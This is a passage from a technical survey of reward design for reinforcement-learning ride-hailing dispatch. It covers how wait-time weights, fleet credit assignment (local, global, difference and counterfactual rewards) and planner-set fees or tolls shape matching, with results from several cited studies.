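Between 1:1 and 4:1 the weights hardly matter, since the total waits differ by 19 seconds, less than the variation within each row. Outside that range service is much worse. At 8:1 riders are matched immediately but then wait 29 minutes for the car to arrive, a pattern known as a wild goose chase. At 1:8 they wait 37 minutes for a match, and the pickup is only 52 seconds shorter than with equal weights.

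Tang and colleagues attribute the 8:1 result to matching everyone at once, which uses up the nearby drivers. Castillo and colleagues would explain it the same way. Tang and colleagues also tested a hand-written rule that immediately assigns the nearest available driver, and its riders waited 212 seconds for a match and 825 for a pickup. The rule should behave much like a policy that always matches at once, yet its pickups were half as long. It probably searches only nearby, since Tang and colleagues say that its riders have to wait for a new driver once the nearby ones are gone. If so, the distance limit kept drivers from being sent to the most distant riders.

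Matching every 20 seconds gave 201 and 842 seconds, so batching did not shorten pickups here as it had in Manhattan, probably because cars were too scarce. When riders wait over three minutes for a match even under an instant rule, there is usually a queue, and waiting another 20 seconds adds few new options.

The adaptive reward gave the lowest total wait, and its waits varied less than those under the fixed weights. The waits changed little when Tang and colleagues varied the share of late requests they allowed. With 2.5% allowed, the matching wait was 188 seconds and the pickup wait was 538, and with 7.5% they were 193 and 531. Random changes of up to 20% in travel times across the city added two seconds to the matching wait and eight to the pickup wait, while simulated accidents added 12 and 43.

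The reward mattered about as much as the design of the network. A plain network with the same number of parameters reached 208 and 577 seconds, a total of 785, presumably with the adaptive reward. The sixteen-expert network did no better with any fixed ratio.

### Scoring each policy on its own weights

Tang and colleagues call the behaviour at both extremes reward hacking, and also blame reward hacking for the weaker test results at 1:1 and 4:1. If they are right, each policy should score well on the reward it was trained to maximise. The average waits allow a rough check. Multiplying each wait by its weight and adding the two gives a weighted total, where lower is better. The table compares each policy's total with the adaptive policy's, using the first policy's weights for both.

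| Weights (matching:pickup) | Cost of the policy trained on these weights | Cost of the adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1:8 | 5,884 | 4,373 |
| 1:4 | 3,391 | 2,277 |
| 1:1 | 791 | 705 |
| 4:1 | 1,564 | 1,248 |
| 8:1 | 1,746 | 1,972 |

Only the 8:1 policy outscores the adaptive policy under the weights it was trained with. Its riders wait far longer in total, but its reward weights a second of matching wait eight times as heavily as a second of pickup wait, and by that measure it is the best of the eight policies. The adaptive policy would score higher than the 8:1 policy at any ratio below about 6.75:1. The long total waits at 8:1 therefore result from the choice of weights rather than a failure of training.

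At 1:8 the opposite happened. The policy trained on those weights has a 35% higher cost than the adaptive policy, which never trained on them. The policy trained on equal weights also has a lower cost, at 4,347. Even a designer who cared eight times as much about pickups would not want to hold riders for 37 minutes, because other policies achieve a lower cost without doing so.

The 4:1 policy has longer waits of both kinds than the adaptive policy, so it is worse under any positive weights. The adaptive reward must therefore have helped training find a better policy, as well as expressing a different preference between the waits. Part of the shortfall may also be because policies that suited the training periods did less well in the new ones.

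This check is approximate because the training reward adds up waits step by step and discounts later ones, and its pickup weight can change with congestion. The averages also vary a lot. The standard deviation of the matching wait at 1:8 is 910 seconds, and the 8:1 policy's advantage of 226 is about one standard deviation of its pickup wait. But Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight experts, with 32 experts and with a different training method. In every case, the 8:1 policy still beats the adaptive one under 8:1 weights, and the 1:8 policy still loses to it under 1:8 weights.

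### Wrong objective, loophole or failed optimisation

A dispatcher that serves riders badly after training can have one of three faults, and each needs a different repair:

- Wrong objective: the reward measures what the designer meant it to measure, but it asks for the wrong balance. The policy scores well, and the designer has to change the weights.
- Exploited loophole: the policy scores well through behaviour that the reward fails to charge for. The designer has to change what the reward counts.
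- Failed optimisation: the policy scores badly even on its own reward. The designer has to improve the training.

The 8:1 policy had the wrong objective. Its reward counted the 29-minute pickups correctly and gave them too little weight.

The 1:8 policy looks like failed optimisation, although it could be exploiting a loophole in the reward. If the reward penalises pickup time only once the platform assigns a car, then at 1:8 a 456-second pickup incurs about the same penalty as leaving the rider unassigned for an hour. With less than an hour left in the simulated day, the controller would incur a smaller penalty by never assigning that rider a car. The average waits cannot show whether this happened because they do not include how many riders were still unmatched at the end of the day.

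Bao and colleagues saw a clear case of failed optimisation. Their reward penalised every second that a rider spent unmatched, so holding requests forever was a poor strategy, but their first controller learned to do it. The controller received a small waiting penalty every second and a large pickup penalty only when it made a match, so early in training matching seemed worse than waiting. The total reward fell during training and stayed low, which rules out a loophole, because exploiting one would have raised the reward. They fixed the problem with reward shaping, which gives more frequent feedback without changing which policy is best.

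Tang and colleagues report that the reward rose in training under all the fixed weights, but this is weaker evidence because a policy can improve on a poor start and still end up far from the best score.

The definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which compares the trained policy with an ordinary one, gives a different result for 1:8. Here the ordinary policy is the instant rule, and the true objective is total waiting time. Riders wait 1,037 seconds in total under the rule and much longer under both the 8:1 and the 1:8 policies. Yet the 1:8 policy scores better than the rule by its own weights (5,884 against 6,812, where lower is better). Its behaviour therefore counts as reward hacking if its reward correlates with total waiting time under the rule, which nobody has measured. The label would be defensible, but it suggests that the reward needs fixing when better training might be enough.

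### Cars that never merge

In a well-known example of a loophole, self-driving cars blocked motorway on-ramps to raise the average speed. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that this behaviour depended on the size of the neural network controlling the cars.

Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the motorway cars greatly outnumbered the stopped ones and no longer had to brake. But it made the average commute, the true objective, much longer.

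Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings, which also included pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. Five of the nine lowered the true score as the networks grew, and in four of those five the behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size. Four of the nine, like the rewards in the San Francisco experiment, counted the right things with the wrong weights. Only one of these four did harm as the networks grew, although in another, longer training eventually lowered the true score. Wrong weights are often harmless, which is consistent with the flat results between 1:1 and 4:1.

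The size of the network mattered less in San Francisco. At 8:1, riders waited 26 minutes for a pickup with 8 experts and 29 minutes with 16 or 32, so all three networks reached the bad state. Changing the weights caused the sudden change, at a threshold somewhere between 4:1 and 8:1. In both experiments, tests on one side of the threshold would have given little warning of the behaviour on the other side.

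High speed goes with short commutes among ordinary drivers, but Pan and colleagues found the opposite relation in the behaviour of their trained networks. Training takes the traffic into situations that human drivers rarely produce. Past dispatch records are a weak test of a new reward for the same reason. They may show that fast matching goes with satisfied riders, but they come from a dispatcher that did not send cars across the city to match riders quickly.

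Laidlaw and colleagues propose keeping the trained policy close to the ordinary one by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the policy reaches situations that are rare under ordinary behaviour. They prove that this can guarantee an improvement on the true objective. The penalty has to be larger when the reward correlates less with the true objective. The method did better on the true objective than training on the faulty reward alone in traffic, pandemic control, insulin dosing and language model training.

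The penalty depends on the situations a policy reaches as well as on its individual actions, which could matter a lot in dispatch. A controller that holds requests only slightly more often than usual takes almost the same actions at each step, but over an hour it can build up a queue that the ordinary dispatcher would never allow. This change would raise a penalty on unusual queues much more than a penalty on unusual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test their method on a fleet, where it also has a drawback. If the existing dispatcher already sends cars on wild goose chases, a policy that stays close to it will do the same.

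## Dividing the reward among the vehicles of one fleet

In multi-agent training, every vehicle receives its own reward. After choosing what the whole fleet should maximise, the designer must derive these individual rewards from the fleet's result, a task researchers call the credit assignment problem. The obvious solution is a local reward, based on each vehicle's own trips. Local rewards add up to the fleet's total, but that total can fall well below its maximum when each vehicle maximises only its own share.

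Suppose two cars are equally close to two requests, one worth $7 and the other $3, and each car picks one. If both pick the same request, the platform gives it to one of them at random and nobody serves the other rider. A car that picks the $7 request earns $7 if the other car picks the $3 one, and $3.50 on average if both pick the $7 one. Either is more than the $3 request can pay, so both cars pick the $7 request. The fleet then earns $7 instead of $10, and one rider gets no car. The same thing happens whenever one fare is more than twice the other.

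A robotaxi company can fix this by training its cars on a different reward. A company whose human drivers keep their fares would have to change what the drivers earn.

### Paying every car the fleet's total

The simplest alternative is a global reward, which gives every car the fleet's total reward. If one car is going for the $7 fare, the other receives 7 for pursuing the same fare and 10 for taking the $3 request, so it takes the $3 request.

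Rewarding each car with the fleet's total earnings works well with two cars, but in a large fleet that reward is mostly noise. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has earnings that vary independently from one step to the next, with a standard deviation of $5. The fleet's total then has a standard deviation of about $158. If one action is worth $3 more than another, a car could learn this from its own earnings after trying each action about 22 times. From the fleet's total, it would need about 22,000 tries of each, because the number of tries grows in proportion to the size of the fleet. Li and colleagues suspect that noise from other drivers explains the poor results of their average-income reward.

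A global reward also rewards vehicles for work they did not do. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (2020) describes how lazy agents receive more reward than their contribution justifies and have little reason to improve, while diligent agents receive low rewards for good actions because others did badly.

Some designs mix the two rewards. Ke, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Online Matching for Ride-Sourcing Services with Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made each request an agent that decides whether to enter the next round of matching or wait. Its own reward is a constant for a successful match minus the pickup time, and it trains on

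ρ × own reward + (1 − ρ) × average reward of all requests

where ρ lies between 0 and 1. The choice between local and global rewards thus arises for a service objective as well as for revenue.

### Paying each car for what it adds

A difference reward compares the fleet's result with what it would have been without the car. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) writes it as

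Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

where G is the fleet's result, z describes what all the agents do, and z₋ᵢ is the same situation with agent i's contribution removed. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, called an early version the "wonderful life utility", because it measures how the world would differ if the agent had never existed.

If both cars go for the $7 fare, removing either one doesn't change the fleet's earnings, so each receives a reward of 0. If one car takes the $3 request instead, the fleet earns $10 with that car and $7 without it, so the car receives a reward of 3.

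| The other car | This car | Own expected earnings | Fleet total | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goes for $7 | goes for $7 | $3.50 | $7 | $0 |
| goes for $7 | goes for $3 | $3 | $10 | $3 |
| goes for $3 | goes for $7 | $7 | $10 | $7 |
| goes for $3 | goes for $3 | $1.50 | $3 | $0 |

The subtracted term doesn't depend on what the car does, so an action that raises the car's difference reward by $3 also raises the fleet's total by $3. Most of the noise also disappears, because a fare that another car collects across town appears in both terms and cancels. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes this as a better signal-to-noise ratio than a shared team reward usually gives.

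Difference rewards still don't guarantee the best result. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) explains that with aligned rewards of this kind, the best joint behaviour is an equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its own action alone. But bad equilibria can also exist. For example, two cars might each be driving ten minutes to a rider who is right next to the other car. If only one car switches, both head for the same rider and the fleet loses a fare, so neither has a reason to switch. A central matching step can swap their assignments.

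Calculating a difference reward exactly would mean rerunning the simulation without each car in turn. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, estimate something similar with a critic during training. Their method, COMA, compares the action an agent took with its average action, while the other agents' actions stay fixed:

Aᵢ = Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σ π(a′ᵢ) Q(s, a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

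Q is the critic's estimate of the fleet's future reward, a₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions, and π(a′ᵢ) is the probability that agent i chooses action a′ᵢ. The sum is the counterfactual baseline.

Suppose one car is going for the $7 fare and the second car currently chases the same fare with probability 0.8. The second car's baseline is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.6. Taking the $3 request scores 10 − 7.6 = +2.4 and chasing the $7 fare scores 7 − 7.6 = −0.6, so training makes the second car more likely to take the $3 request. Foerster and colleagues found that COMA learned faster and performed better in the end than similar methods in the video game StarCraft. They also warned that such critics are harder to train with many agents.

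### Zone averages and destination terms

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2018) used a simpler correction in *Efficient Collaborative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Fleet Management*. They trained idle cars to reposition themselves in a simulator built on DiDi's data, with an average of 5,356 cars available at each step. Each car's reward was the average revenue of all the cars arriving in the same zone.

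Averaging does not solve the two-car problem, because the $3.50 that attracts both cars is already an average. Lin and colleagues point this out with orders worth 100 and 10, where both cars go for the larger order because each receives an average of 50. Averaging rewards a car for fares that others would have served without it, but the reward should depend on how much the extra car adds.

Averaging the reward still works much better than giving every car the zone's undivided total. If the two fares were $7 and $6, undivided totals would still send both cars to the $7 fare, while averages would send one car to each. In the simulator, the undivided reward raised revenue by 5.75% over no repositioning, and the averaged reward raised it by 15.27%. The response rate was 81.8% without repositioning, 88.1% with undivided rewards and 95.0% with averaged ones. Averaging therefore improved both revenue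 and the chance of getting a car, as it would in the two-car example, but Lin and colleagues did not report waiting times.

They improved the result further without changing the reward. After training, they used the learned values in a central calculation that also kept the number of cars sent to each group of zones close to the number of expected orders. After fuel costs, this earned 0.8% more than letting the cars choose, with a quarter fewer empty moves.

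The destination term of Li and colleagues accounts for an effect that a driver's own fare does not reflect. A driver who ends a trip among many idle cars makes it harder for those cars to find riders. The term equals requests minus drivers at the destination. It has a small weight and applies only when requests outnumber drivers at the pickup point, which is when a driver's choice of trip matters most.

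With the term, independent drivers' destinations scored 59% better on this measure than under random assignment, compared with 1% worse without it. But the term is a hand-written guess at what a car adds. It gives every driver heading for the same busy area the same bonus, even if ten drivers are going there for three requests. Unlike a difference reward, it also changes the total that the fleet maximises, so too large a weight could make drivers give up good fares to reach busy places.

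### Global rewards for robotaxi dispatch

*Global Rewards in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppe, Enders and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a global reward improves on a local one when the rest of the dispatcher stays the same. It starts from the system in *Hybrid Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Mobility on Demand Systems* (Enders, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), in which every possible pairing of a car with a request is an agent. Each agent accepts or rejects its pairing, and a central step then picks the best compatible set. In the 2022 system, an agent whose pairing goes ahead receives that trip's profit, and all the others receive zero.

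The fleet's reward was profit, calculated as fares of $5.00 a kilometre minus costs of $4.50 for every kilometre driven, including empty ones. The reward had no separate term for waiting, but in the extended version of the paper (2023), a car earns the fare only if it reaches the rider within five minutes.

Purely global rewards became harder to use as the fleet grew. With 18 or 24 cars, training failed in a third of the runs and took about ten times as many steps in the rest. With 100 cars, training failed altogether, both with purely global rewards and with a fixed mix of local and global rewards. Hoppe and colleagues solved this by starting with the local reward and gradually moving to the global one during training.

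The scheduled version was trained and tested on New York taxi trips from 2015, using one hour of each working day. The table compares its average profit with that of the local reward and of a greedy rule, which takes requests in order and accepts any that a car can serve at a profit.

| Zones and cars | Requests the greedy rule accepts | Profit against local reward | Profit against greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
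| 5 zones, 15 cars | 78% | +0.5% | +2.5% |
| 11 zones, 6 cars | 22% | −0.2% | +2.8% |
| 11 zones, 18 cars | 47% | +0.2% | +2.8% |
| 11 zones, 24 cars | 55% | +1.9% | +3.5% |
| 38 zones, 100 cars | 50% | +0.6% | +2.4% |

The gain over the local reward reached 6% on individual days, but in the second and third rows the average difference could easily be chance. Hoppe and colleagues explain that the gain is small when some car is almost always free, or when cars are hardly ever idle. The 100-car test kept only every twentieth request, so its scale is far below that of a commercial fleet.

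The scheduled version improved one measure of service as well as profit. With 24 cars, the dispatcher rejected 15.5% of profitable requests, down from 17.6% under the local reward. These figures exclude requests that even the nearest car could not serve at a profit. Rejections fell more for trips to zones without cars, from 16.4% to 13.6%, than for trips to zones with more than two, from 20.2% to 18.5%. The dispatcher thus learned a preference from the fleet's profit much like the one Li and colleagues wrote in by hand. Hoppe and colleagues did not report how long riders waited.

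The counterfactual baseline probably contributed little to these gains. In the two-car example, the scores cancel when weighted by their probabilities (0.2 × 2.4 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0). Hoppe and colleagues' training method averages over both actions in this way, and they proved that COMA's baseline then removes everything from the learning signal except a term that encourages randomness. They replaced it with baselines that do not depend on the policy's current probabilities. But because the probabilities sum to one, such a baseline adds the same constant whatever the policy does, so it should not affect the direction of training.

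Their results are consistent with this. With 18 cars, the purely global version without a baseline earned 1.2% more than the scheduled version, and the three with a baseline earned 0.3% to 2.3% more. With 24 cars, the version without a baseline earned 2.7% less than the scheduled version, and the three with a baseline earned 1.2% to 3.5% less. The useful comparison seems to come from the critic, which already estimates the fleet's profit both for accepting and for rejecting, with the other agents' actions held fixed.

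### Learning how much each zone should care about the others

In *CoopRide* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), each zone of the city is an agent that chooses which orders its drivers serve. A zone's own reward is the total price of those orders, but the zone trains on a weighted sum of all the zones' rewards. The system also learns the weights. After each update of the dispatching policy, it calculates how changing the weights would have altered the citywide total, then adjusts them to increase that total.

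In Haikou, China, most of each zone's weight was first on its own reward, then on its neighbours' rewards, and only later on those of distant zones. Hoppe and colleagues had set a similar order by hand, from local to global rewards.

Wang and colleagues tested CoopRide in simulators with 1,000 to 2,000 drivers. They also trained a version in which every zone received the citywide total, which isolates the effect of the learned weights. Revenue in the table is scaled so that random dispatch equals 100.

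| City | Revenue, citywide total | Revenue, learned weights | Response rate, citywide total | Response rate, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haikou | 120.5 | 124.7 | 65.4% | 67.9% |
| Chengdu | 105.9 | 108.0 | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| New York | 106.8 | 111.0 | 68.5% | 72.0% |

The learned weights raised revenue by 2% to 4% and the share of riders who got a car by 2.6 to 4.0 percentage points. CoopRide's advantage over earlier dispatchers was larger, but it also came from changes to the network and to how the system chooses actions.

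In Chengdu, CoopRide served about 13% more requests than CoRide, the earlier method with the highest revenue, but earned only 0.5% more, so its average fare must have been about 11% lower. The extra riders were mostly making cheap, short trips. Wang and colleagues reported no waiting times, and their simulator could hardly have measured them well because it works in ten-minute steps and matches the selected orders to drivers within a zone at random.

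### Comparing each car with the fleet's average

*One Step is Enough* gives each car a reward for its own decisions, but one that includes service. When a robotaxi takes a new passenger, its reward is

constant + income − operating cost − lateness penalty − added travel time

with a weight on each term. The lateness penalty counts the passengers who will now arrive after their scheduled time, and the last term covers the extra travel time for everyone the car is serving. A car that takes nobody receives zero. The method, one-step policy optimisation, then subtracts the fleet's average reward in that minute and divides by the standard deviation.

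This comparison removes noise from conditions that affect all cars alike, such as a busy hour, but doesn't measure what a car adds. If the two cars in the example take different requests, the one with the $3 fare scores below average although it did the right thing. In a large fleet, that car would still score higher than one that carried no passengers. A central matching step prevents two cars from taking the same request.

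The method also ignores where a trip ends. *One Step is Enough* justifies this by assuming that the cars are identical and that trips soon scatter them across the city, so a car's present position hardly affects its future earnings. If these assumptions hold, Li and colleagues' destination term is unnecessary. The assumption that cars soon scatter is least plausible in a city where they get stuck in quiet suburbs.

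The supporting proof shows that differences in the cars' future rewards are small relative to the total future reward, but the method requires them to be small relative to the reward for a single trip. In the Manhattan test, the standard deviation of future rewards was 13.45% of their average. The training half-hour had 3,726 requests for 1,000 cars, or about 3.7 per car, so the standard deviation could be roughly half the reward for one trip, though some of the variation is luck.

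A harder test used a half-hour of evening trips in Queens, with 2,024 requests and 500 cars. All the methods trained on similar rewards, so the test also shows how the global reward of Hoppe and colleagues affects waiting. BMG-Q is an earlier method that uses local rewards but lets each car take account of its neighbours. Times are in minutes.

| Method | Requests served | Matching wait | Pickup wait | Detour |
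|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enders and colleagues (local) | 61% | 2.25 | 13.39 | 0.85 |
| Hoppe and colleagues (local and global) | 63% | 2.18 | 13.45 | 0.53 |
| BMG-Q (local) | 66% | 0.27 | 12.98 | 1.08 |
| One-step policy optimisation | 67% | 0.21 | 11.88 | 2.21 |

Adding the global reward to the method of Enders and colleagues raised the total reward by 4%, served slightly more riders and shortened detours, but left waiting times almost unchanged. Of the eight methods tested, one-step policy optimisation had the shortest pickups and the longest detours. Its total reward was 3% higher than BMG-Q's, but its riders gained almost no time overall because they waited 1.16 minutes less and spent 1.13 minutes more on detours.

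### The total stays the same

Dividing the reward better makes the agents pursue the fleet's stated total more closely, but does not correct flaws in that total. In the earlier example with twelve cars, a difference reward based on trips would give a car a reward of five for an hour in the centre and two for an hour in the suburb, so all twelve cars would still go to the centre.

The profit reward of Hoppe and colleagues has a similar gap. At their prices, a trip loses money whenever the empty drive to the rider is longer than a ninth of the ride. A three-kilometre ride is therefore unprofitable if the nearest car is more than about 330 metres away. Better credit assignment helps the fleet find every profitable rider, but gives it no reason to serve an unprofitable one unless the trip takes the car somewhere useful.

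A penalty for unserved riders can change whether the second car takes the $3 request. Suppose serving that request costs $4 and serving the $7 request costs nothing. The fleet earns $6 if it serves both riders and $7 if it ignores the $3 request, so the second car's difference reward for serving that rider is −$1, and it stays where it is. If the company subtracts $2 from the fleet's total for each unserved rider, the total is $6 with the second car's trip and $5 without it, so the difference reward becomes +$1 and the car serves the rider.

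## Changing what self-interested drivers earn

A robotaxi company can add a penalty for unserved riders to its cars' reward, and the cars will learn to avoid it. Human drivers respond to what they earn, so if the penalty doesn't affect their earnings, they will keep choosing the $7 request over the $3 one as long as it pays better.

In *Reward Design for Driver Repositioning Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shou and Di (2020) distinguish a reward from reward design. The reward is the net income that a driver tries to maximise. Reward design is how a planner, such as a platform or a city government, changes that income, for example by taking a larger commission in a crowded district. Shou and Di criticise Li and colleagues' destination term because it is part of the training reward but not of anyone's pay, so real drivers may ignore the policy it produces.

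### A fee on the $7 request

Shou and Di use the same two fares. Their two drivers start in opposite corners of a city of four square zones, and the requests appear in the other two corners, so either driver can reach either request in one step. Without a fee, both drivers again go to the $7 request.

Now let the platform deduct a fee c from what the driver receives for the $7 request. Two drivers who both go there expect (7 − c)/2 each, while a driver who leaves for the other request earns $3. Leaving pays if

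(7 − c)/2 < 3, which means c > 1.

Shou and Di set the fee at $1.10. Competing for the more expensive request is then worth $2.95, so one driver switches to the $3 request and both riders get a car, without any change in prices. But if the fee exceeds $5.50, both drivers prefer to compete for the $3 request, and the other rider goes unserved.

A bonus of 51 cents on the $3 request would also be enough. The fee has to be about twice as large because a driver who competes for the $7 request expects to pay it only half the time.

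### A planner above, learning drivers below

In a real city, nobody can work out the right charge by hand. Shou and Di write the task as a problem with two levels:

- Upper level: the planner chooses a charge α to maximise a score f(α).
- Lower level: given α, each driver learns the policy that maximises their own total income.

For each charge, simulated drivers train until they approach an equilibrium. The planner then scores the result and tries another charge.

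The drivers learn by an actor-critic method. The actor is a network that gives the probability of each move, and the critic guides its training. With thousands of drivers, a critic could not feasibly consider every combination of their moves.

The mean-field approximation solves this by replacing the other drivers with a single average one. It first treats a driver's competition as a set of pairwise encounters with neighbouring drivers, then summarises those neighbours in one number:

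Q(o, a, everyone else's moves) ≈ Q(o, a, ā)

Here Q is the critic's estimate of the driver's future income, o is the driver's own zone and the time, and a is the driver's move. Shou and Di define ā as the number of requests divided by the number of drivers in the zone the driver enters. In the example without a fee, the critic learns a value of $7 for the $7 zone when ā is 1 and $3.50 when ā is ½.

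Training updates Q after each step in much the same way as it updates V(s), the value of a place. The actor then raises the probability of a move if the move's Q, averaged over the levels of competition the driver may face, is above the average for that zone and time. All drivers share one actor and one critic, and the actor's only inputs are the driver's zone and the time.

Training is slow. For New York it took about 38 hours on one graphics processor for a single charge, so testing a hundred charges in turn would take more than five months. Shou and Di save tests with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a curve through the scores so far and estimates how uncertain the curve is between them. The next charge to test is the one with the highest value of

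estimated score + k × standard deviation

where k grows slowly with the number of tests. This favours charges that look good and charges about which little is known. The search ends when it proposes nearly the same charge five times in a row.

### One hundred drivers and seventy requests

In the first case study, one hundred drivers choose between a zone with fifty $10 requests and a zone with twenty $4.90 requests. Without a charge, they all choose the $10 zone, where each expects to earn $5, so the platform serves 71% of requests.

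The platform charges drivers a share of the fare in any zone with more drivers than requests:

share = α × (1 − requests / drivers)

It then scores the outcome as

f = 0.6 × response rate + 0.4 × (1 − share of all fares taken by the charge)

The second term is there because a very high charge would spread the drivers out but might also make them quit.

The best α worked out by hand is 0.58, which sends twenty drivers to the cheaper zone and raises the score from 0.83 to 0.93. Bayesian optimisation found an α of 0.55 and a score of 0.90, an improvement of 8.4%. The second score is lower mainly because the trained drivers choose at random. If each has a 20% chance of going to the cheaper zone, the number who go varies, and on average between one and two of the twenty riders there get no ride.

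The table adds what a bonus of $1.35 per trip in the cheaper zone would do instead, calculated from the same figures.

| | No charge | Charge in the $10 zone | Bonus in the $4.90 zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers in each zone | 100 and 0 | 80 and 20 | 80 and 20 |
| Requests served | 50 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Average driver income | $5.00 | $4.90 | $6.25 |
| Platform receives | $0 | $108 | −$27 |

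The charge takes 18% of fares, but drivers' average income falls by only 2% because they complete twenty more trips. The score therefore overstates drivers' losses. It also doesn't count the platform's own money, so the bonus would score a perfect 1.0. If the platform already took an ordinary commission of more than about 22%, its commission on the extra trips would cover the bonus.

Whether the platform imposes a charge depends on the weights. If the response rate's weight were below about 0.39, the best charge would be zero, and the twenty riders in the cheaper zone would get no cars.

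This objective includes riders' chance of getting a car but not their waiting times, and it does not distinguish between zones. The twenty riders therefore gain only because serving them raises the overall rate.

### A $5.10 toll in New York

In the second case study, the planner is a city government. Shou and Di used New York taxi records from May 2014, before ride-hailing apps became widespread there, and kept only the weekday evening peak from 4 to 8 p.m., with about 100,000 trips a day. They simulated 12,000 yellow taxis and 5,000 green ones on a grid of 337 one-kilometre squares. Green taxis are not allowed to pick up riders at the airports or in most of Manhattan.

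Taxis pay a toll to enter the business district between 19th and 59th Streets. An empty taxi's driver bears it, and a passenger bears it if one is on board. The planners want fewer taxis in the district but also want to avoid sending too many people to the subway. Their score is

f = −(0.2 × share of taxis in the district + 0.8 × added subway crowding)

Added crowding is the number of passengers without a taxi, relative to normal subway use, averaged over the twenty busiest squares. The best toll was $5.10.

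| | No toll | $5.10 toll |
|---|---|---|
| Share of taxis in the district | 32% | 26% |
| Added subway crowding | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Average driver reward | 79.3 | 75.2 |

The planners' score improved by 7.9%, but taxi service got worse. Crowding caused by unserved riders rose by about a sixth, and drivers earned 5% less. The planners accepted this because they gave more weight to the fall in taxis.

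Riders who don't get a taxi affect this score only by adding to the number of people on the subway. A rider who gives up on a taxi at a large station hardly changes the score, and one outside the twenty busiest squares doesn't change it at all. The score also omits waiting times and prices. Shou and Di assume that a fare increase of x% reduces demand by 0.22x%, so adding $5.10 to a $10 ride would reduce requests for such rides by about 11%.

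The best toll depends heavily on the weights. It is zero with no weight on traffic, $4.20 with a weight of 0.1, and around $10, the highest that Shou and Di allowed, with a weight above 0.5. Their method finds a good toll for given priorities, but the city has to set those priorities.

In later work, such a planner takes more into account. *Dynamic multi-agent deep reinforcement learning-based pricing and incentivization approach* (Kadem, Ameli and colleagues, 2026) trains a public authority to set public transport incentives and a shared-mobility company to set its own fares. In a simulated morning peak, the incentives cut commuters' costs by around 20% and emissions by about 10%. *No-Regret Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Application to Electric Ride-Hailing* (2025) puts competing fleets at the lower level and lets the planner learn incentives without knowing the fleets' objectives.

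### Drivers who differ, refuse or get in each other's way

Shou and Di assume that drivers are identical and fully rational, but identical drivers can be hard to separate. In their two-car example, the drivers start in different zones, so one shared policy can send them different ways. If both started in the same place with the $1.10 fee, each would choose the $7 request about 99% of the time, because at that rate both requests pay equally well. Both drivers would then choose it 98% of the time. A $4 fee would make each request worth $3, and the drivers would split up half the time, which is the maximum for two drivers choosing independently by the same rule. The problem shrinks in large groups, where random choices even out.

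*On the Relocation Behavior of Ride-sourcing Drivers*, a survey of 576 American drivers, found that strategies for finding riders varied considerably between groups. Surge pay attracted drivers, and long drives deterred them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied repositioning advice meant to help drivers on a large Asian platform. It found that drivers were less likely to follow the advice when it conflicted with their own experience of that place and time, or with what other drivers were doing. *i-Rebalance* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a field study of 99 drivers to estimate which drivers will accept which recommendations, and personalises its advice accordingly.

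The mean-field method relies on the assumption that the platform assigns orders at random within a zone. With one request and two drivers, each driver has a 50% chance of getting it, so the ratio ā is all a driver needs to know. Actual dispatchers usually consider pickup distance, so two drivers in the same zone can have very different chances, and the same charge will affect them differently.

A charge may also lead to more than one equilibrium. Shou and Di noticed that repeated training under the same charge gave slightly different scores. The differences could be much larger in a market that can settle into either short or long pickups, like the one in *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms*. A planner who tests a charge while pickups are short could badly misjudge how it will work if they become long.

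### Bonuses when drivers only might respond

Platforms such as Uber and Lyft now show drivers maps of zones that pay extra. *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) sets these bonuses using a model in which a higher bonus makes a driver more likely, but not certain, to come. The bonus can also bring in drivers who are offline or working for a competitor. The objective is the platform's profit, which is the value of each match minus the bonus. Drivers who would have been in the zone anyway also collect the bonus, so a shortage alone doesn't justify paying one.

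In a test with 150 zones, Xu and colleagues varied the budget and the number of drivers. The table shows the share of requests the platform matched.

| Bonus budget | Half as many drivers as requests | Equal numbers | 10% more drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.6% | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| 300 | 54.5% | 96.3% | 100% |
| 500 | 57.7% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 62.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,200 | 64.0% | 100% | 100% |

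Here a profit objective also got more riders a car, especially when drivers were scarce. But once every rider had a match, profit could rise without any more riders being served. With 10% more drivers than requests, raising the budget from 300 to 1,200 increased profit by another 5% because the platform could make more valuable matches. This could still help riders if the more valuable matches are nearby, as Xu and colleagues assumed in their New York test.

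That test used taxi demand from 2015 in about 1,400 zones, with invented figures for drivers' responses. In nine two-minute periods, the method earned 2.38% to 8.43% more than the best alternative. It finds usable bonuses within two minutes, whereas Shou and Di's method took 38 hours of training for one toll. However, it plans only one short period at a time and relies on a formula for drivers' behaviour. When Xu and colleagues introduced errors of up to 50% into the numbers in that formula, average profit fell by at most 3.25%, and the worst single case lost 7.6%.

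### When selfish drivers serve riders better

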